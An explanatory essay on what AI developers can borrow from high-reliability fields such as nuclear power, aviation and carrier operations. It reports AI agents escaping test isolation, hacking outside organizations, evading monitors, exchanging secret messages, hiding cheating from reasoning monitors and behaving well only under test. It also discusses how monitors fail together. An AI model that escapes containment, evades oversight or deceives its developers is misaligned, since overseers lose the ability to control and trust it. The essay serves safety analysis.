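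Some people look to nuclear power for a better arrangement. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (L.A. Times, 2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, argues that AI companies should do something similar. The accident gave nuclear companies a strong common interest, because public support for their industry fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science. AI companies may have a similar interest after July 2026. But nuclear companies also knew that the government could impose stricter rules or close a plant, and the board member doubts that the government can still credibly threaten AI companies.

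Anthropic has committed to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and Amodei says the first have started work. These evaluators could become the equivalent of the federal inspectors who work full time at nuclear plants, but for now, unlike the inspectors, they can stay only as long as the company invites them.

### Drift toward failure

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that weak oversight is one of four conditions that together make AI developers likely to drift toward a disaster. "Normalization of deviance" is Diane Vaughan's term for this kind of drift. They examined the accident at Three Mile Island, the loss of Challenger, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

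The first condition is pressure to produce. Before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted to delay had to prove the flight was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove it was safe. The second is false assurance from earlier successes. Each shuttle flight that survived damage to its seals made the next one easier to approve, although the seals were no better. Barkett and colleagues see the same reasoning when a developer treats a model's uneventful release as evidence that its tests are good enough for a more capable successor.

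The third condition is structural secrecy. Large organizations divide up work and send reports up a hierarchy, so a warning may never reach someone who can act on it, even if nobody hides it. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who have publicly left AI companies and complained that products came first. The fourth condition is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. AI developers similarly write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

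The most useful part of the argument is that a company can gradually become less safe while following all its own rules. This fits the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a planned test. It also means a developer with a long safety policy and a large safety team may be less safe than it appears.

The argument is weaker as a prediction. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters and looked for what preceded them, the reverse of the Berkeley group's selection problem. Companies that never had a disaster may also have had deadlines, overconfident managers and friendly regulators. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this in part, noting that their cases show how the four conditions operate, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But if drift occurs even in industries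 that have had few disasters, such as nuclear power and aviation, we cannot infer from finding it in AI companies how likely a disaster is there.

The AI part of the argument also relies on published work and public departures, not on fieldwork inside the companies. Nobody has spent hundreds of hours watching people train and test models the way the Berkeley group watched flight decks. Such a study might find more drift than Barkett and colleagues suspect, or careful habits that outsiders cannot see.

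AI developers are also at a disadvantage because they are young. None of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, and all the organizations in the original Berkeley project took many years to become reliable. When Boeing's practices drifted, it had five decades of experience with the 737 to compare them against. AI developers have no such experience to help them notice drift.

### Stopping is easier, if someone notices

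In some ways AI developers have better conditions than the Berkeley organizations had. A developer can halt a training run, save the model, and resume weeks later, whereas a grid operator cannot halt the grid to think. Halting a run mainly delays the work and leaves chips idle. It is also nearly always safe, as stopping is on a flight deck.

Developers can also practice in ways that the Navy cannot. They can run the same model through a test thousands of times, change one detail and run it again. After an accident, they can put a copy of the model back in the same situation to see whether it does the same thing. Nobody could rerun Three Mile Island with the same operators in the same state of mind. Repeated testing partly makes up for the slow feedback, and a developer with enough money can do a great deal of it.

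Testing offline has limits, however. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, particularly if it can tell the two apart. The isolation can also fail, as it did when the agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet attacked Hugging Face.

If a model causes trouble after release, its developer can withdraw it and restore the previous version, whereas air traffic controllers cannot return a crowded sky to an earlier state. But withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done, and it disrupts customers who have built the model into their own work. Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls every copy. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or someone steals them, other people can keep running the model. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters partly to prevent such theft.

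Agents could eventually remove the slack that makes an AI developer's work more forgiving than a grid operator's. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and persist there. This is a forecast from someone who wants the industry to slow down, and the July incident did little economic damage. But if it came true, switching off the agents on the developer's own machines would no longer be enough to stop them.

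## Which of these practices can AI developers copy?

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had just resigned from OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the company's current policy on severe risks and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that AI labs "need to run like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough redundancy and careful planning that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

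Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a model, finding out what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as wanting "something much closer to perfection the first time". La Porte and Consolini had also thought trial and error too dangerous for the organizations they studied.

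Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports the reply of an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson later told Ezra Klein in an interview that OpenAI had kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it went on training and deploying them. Both accounts can be true, because a company can pause several times a year and still move very fast in between.

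Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his own comparison with aviation on 15 September. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he said "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as models. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’* reports that he later clarified he was not equating the Hugging Face incident with a plane crash. He hoped that learning quickly from small accidents might prevent large ones.

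Robinson wanted to copy the layers of protection that stop a mistake from becoming a crash, and Altman wanted to copy the investigations that follow one. Airlines rely on both. But investigation works only if the accident leaves people able to apply the lesson, and aviation could survive even its worst crashes. Altman accepts some limit on learning from accidents. In an interview described in УНІАН's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*, he said he would not restrict access to AI even if doing so were guaranteed to prevent large-scale hacking and fraud, but he called a serious loss of control unacceptable. Yet both kinds of harm can begin with the same fault. More capable agents could escape a test the same way the agents did in July and do far more damage.

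The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk work, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organization. He was mainly concerned with organizations that use AI, but Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied the idea to developers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), recommending staged releases, internal audits and plans for responding to accidents. They also said these practices would not be enough, and treated competition between developers and loss of control over the models as separate dangers.

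### Authority to stop work

Any sailor can stop work on a flight deck because stopping is safe and nobody punishes a false alarm. A training run is usually safe to stop too, and if false alarms halted it for two hours once a week, it would lose only about 1.2 per cent of its time.

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. The table draws on Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), a Fortune headline, УНІАН, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

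| When reported | Company | What it stopped or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment |
| 2 September | Anthropic | Some training, after its agents had hacked outside organizations |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models, after further unauthorized actions by agents |
| November | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, to give it more time to meet its safety criteria |
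| November | Anthropic | A stage of training, and some tests that gave models internet access |

These were company-wide decisions, and several followed accidents. They are good evidence that executives will sometimes stop, which supports OpenAI's reply to Robinson. But they provide little evidence about whether an engineer who sees something odd can halt a run without asking anyone.

Robinson described a more informative event. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls, but a model in training still got around its restrictions on internet access. The monitoring system should have stopped the run automatically but only warned staff, according to 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, a Bulgarian news report. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese news report, adds that someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.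 Perhaps nobody was watching, or perhaps the people watching spent that time checking whether the alarm was real, whereas a carrier crew would have stopped operations before checking.

A developer could copy this by having monitors halt a run by default and requiring a person to restart it. The main obstacle is the number of alarms. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to bypass safeguards and evade monitoring. If every alarm stopped a large run, staff would soon look for ways to switch the monitor off, and controllers at Washington had already grown used to an alert that was usually wrong. Freezing one agent after a minor alarm and halting the whole run only after a serious one would be more practical.

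Staff also have to believe that nobody will punish them for stopping work. Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company claimed that they had shared sensitive information with outside security parties, according to ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*. If so, OpenAI dismissed them for breaching secrecy, not for stopping work, and it does have secrets worth protecting. But colleagues who aren't sure which kinds of speaking up are allowed may now be less willing to raise an alarm.

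Stopping the whole company is harder, because its rivals may carry on. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that they may find it hard to agree. A developer can still let its own engineers halt a single run without its rivals' consent, so competition is a poor reason not to copy at least that practice.

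### Independent cross-checks

On a carrier, cross-checks work best when the people making them have different information. AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other AI models to monitor them. These monitors are often similar to the agents they watch and may miss the same things. METR also faced this problem when it used an OpenAI model to analyze the Hugging Face attack. A second monitor that misses half of what the first one missed only halves the number of undetected problems, no matter how accurate it is overall.

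There is some direct evidence that models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. The models are now old, and choosing an answer on a test differs from spotting an agent that is breaking the rules. Still, the result suggests that using another company's model as the second monitor would help less than one might expect.

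A check based on different information is likely to help more. One monitor could read the agent's reasoning while a separate program recorded every attempt to connect to the internet. The program could be very simple, and an argument in the agent's reasoning that a forbidden connection was harmless would not change what it recorded. It could have faults that a capable agent might find, but the two checks would be unlikely to miss the same event for the same reason.

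Companies that use different models can also share a weakness. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all worked with the same testing company before their agents escaped from test environments. Three developers that rely on one supplier have less independent protection than they may think, although this overlap doesn't prove that the testing company was at fault.

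People from outside the company can also provide independent checks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI intends to give outside experts the same access as its employees, according to УНІАН. Unlike evaluators on a short investigation such as METR's, those who stay for months learn what normal work looks like, as experienced sailors do. Developers could also choose some evaluators from aviation or nuclear power, who would bring the experience that Robinson never found among his colleagues.

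Evaluators who spend months with a company may also grow close to it, as Perrow suspected of the Berkeley researchers. Their access may achieve little unless they can halt a run or publish a criticism without the company's permission, and only a law could guarantee them that authority.

California lawmakers tried to require yearly outside audits with a bill called SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and state how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it does not require an audit. 24 Chasa reports that the agreement several AI companies made with the White House in September 2026 is not legally binding.

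Even a compulsory audit would need to include realistic tests of safeguards. An auditor could confirm from OpenAI's documents that the company had a monitor for runaway training, but only such a test would have shown that the monitor did not stop the run.

### Reporting near misses without blame

Altman's comparison with aviation is most useful here. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines did not get the warning. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, and all 92 people on board died.

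The FAA set up a system for reporting near misses, and in 1976 handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

This arrangement depends on the FAA's power to punish, because the threat of a penalty gives pilots a reason to report. No regulator has comparable power over most AI near misses, so none can offer to waive a penalty in return for a report. Reporting a near miss would mainly give a company's critics and competitors something to use against it. SB 53 does require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most near misses fall outside its definition. The definition mostly covers events that have already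 killed or injured someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

AI companies publish some figures voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape an isolated environment in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, 10,000 real tasks would produce 150 escape attempts, and an environment that stopped 99 per cent of them would let one or two through. The rate may be quite different in real use, since testers often set up situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. But other developers can still compare a published rate with their own results.

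A warning to people in danger should go out immediately, even if the report to a regulator takes a few days. An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging warns the pilots first and fills in the form later. УНІАН reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the website of an Australian government agency. This was the Medicare portal breach, which OpenAI delayed telling Australia about. During such a delay, the people running a site may not know that it has a weakness others can use. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' activities, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Notifying them is better than staying silent, but the large number also suggests that many outsiders had depended on OpenAI to find out and tell them.

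The rule against blame has a parallel in model training. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens if training penalizes a model whenever a monitor finds an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed this. A developer that penalizes whatever the monitor catches may therefore end up with a monitor that can't detect cheating. It is safer to keep some monitors out of training and use them only to find out what is happening, just as NASA collects reports but does not discipline pilots.

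Collecting reports is easier than acting on them. In Washington, the FAA had plenty of reports but did not move the helicopter route. An AI developer with tens of thousands of incidents to investigate could easily make the same mistake. To avoid it, the developer would need someone with the authority to change how training works and enough time to read the reports properly.

### Rehearsing emergencies

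Carrier crews practice fighting fires because they know roughly what a deck fire will be like and who will have to put it out. Once a fire starts, they have no time to discuss a plan.

AI developers can rehearse at least some emergencies in the same way. Staff could start a harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent, without warning the people on duty, and measure how long they take to stop it. If OpenAI had done this under realistic conditions, it might have discovered that its monitor did not halt the run, and it could have cut the delay from two and a half hours to a few minutes. Holding the drill at night or on a holiday would also show whether the plan depends on one person being available.

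The drill should also cover what happens after the run stops. After July, OpenAI also had to find out which outside systems its agents had reached and tell the people responsible for those systems. Staff can practice this too, with a list of whom to call and a time limit.

Rehearsals can also be dangerous. Test data twice caused American screens to show false warnings of a nuclear attack, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A developer that checks its shutdown procedure by releasing a capable agent might cause the emergency it is preparing for. A simple program can replace the agent in most drills, because the aim is to test the staff and the shutdown switch.

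Drills also take time away from other work, and the Navy sets that time aside for carrier crews. According to Infobae, Robinson described OpenAI's staff as working frantically with no reserves to spare. A company in that state has the money for rehearsals but not the time. It could make time, but only if it accepts later releases.

Some emergencies will still come as a surprise. Before 2026, for example, few people would have designed a drill around agents that secretly exchange messages. People then have to improvise from general skill, as air traffic controllers did on 11 September 2001 after years of guiding aircraft to runways every working day. Staff at an AI company get far less practice at containing runaway agents, which makes the rehearsals they can hold more valuable.

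### Building up the load

Before a deployment, a carrier's crew trains first with single aircraft and then with an increasingly crowded deck. This works because the ship stays the same from week to week. If something goes wrong on a busier day, the crew can go back to fewer aircraft until it has solved the problem.

Iterative deployment sounds like the same practice. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, says in posts that thezvi quotes that he regrets helping to spread the idea. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objects that they release models with flaws they already know about, which gets products out sooner but does not help anyone learn faster. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a great success, and that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, this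 process is how people found out.

Roon's point has some force, since laboratory work alone might have missed many of the problems that appeared in use. But it supports a gradual build-up only if each step has to succeed before the next one begins. A carrier crew that still couldn't land one aircraft safely would not move on to twenty. Brundage objects that AI developers do something close to moving on too early when they release a model despite known flaws.

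Developers do release some products in stages. Exame reports that OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol available for professional use on 17 November 2026 and began adding an everyday version of Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November. Six days is long enough for customers to report obvious faults. But the number of users is only one kind of load, and it may not be the most important one for agents.

Ten agents form 45 possible pairs that can affect each other, while 1,200 form 719,400, so a test with ten agents is weak evidence about what 1,200 will do. A developer could begin with a few agents and no internet access, then add agents, tools and access one at a time, requiring the system to pass a test at each step. If it added two at once, it would not know which had caused a new problem. This process would have to start inside the company, before any customer uses the model. According to Exame,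 Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

AI developers lack the stable system that this practice requires. Each new model may behave differently from the last, so a developer would have to start again from a low load every few months while competitors pressed it to skip steps. The Navy also uses referees to decide whether a ship is ready, and even they adjusted their judgment when a crew arrived short of training. An AI developer that acts as its own referee will lower the standard even more easily.

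It also has to know what to look for at each step. According to Exame, Axios reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are more capable than any released so far but have become harder to control in internal tests. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. The companies had not agreed to a limit when Axios reported this.

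Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the same conference as Altman that "Safety is an engineering problem", according to ITPro. If he is right, developers can keep raising the load as their containment and monitoring improve, as naval crews did with better decks and landing aids. Robinson also wants better containment and monitoring, but he told Klein that making a model want what its developers want is "a science problem" and that "we don't know how". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports one reason for his doubt: a model may recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. A developer could then complete every step of a careful build-up and still not know how the model would behave at full load.
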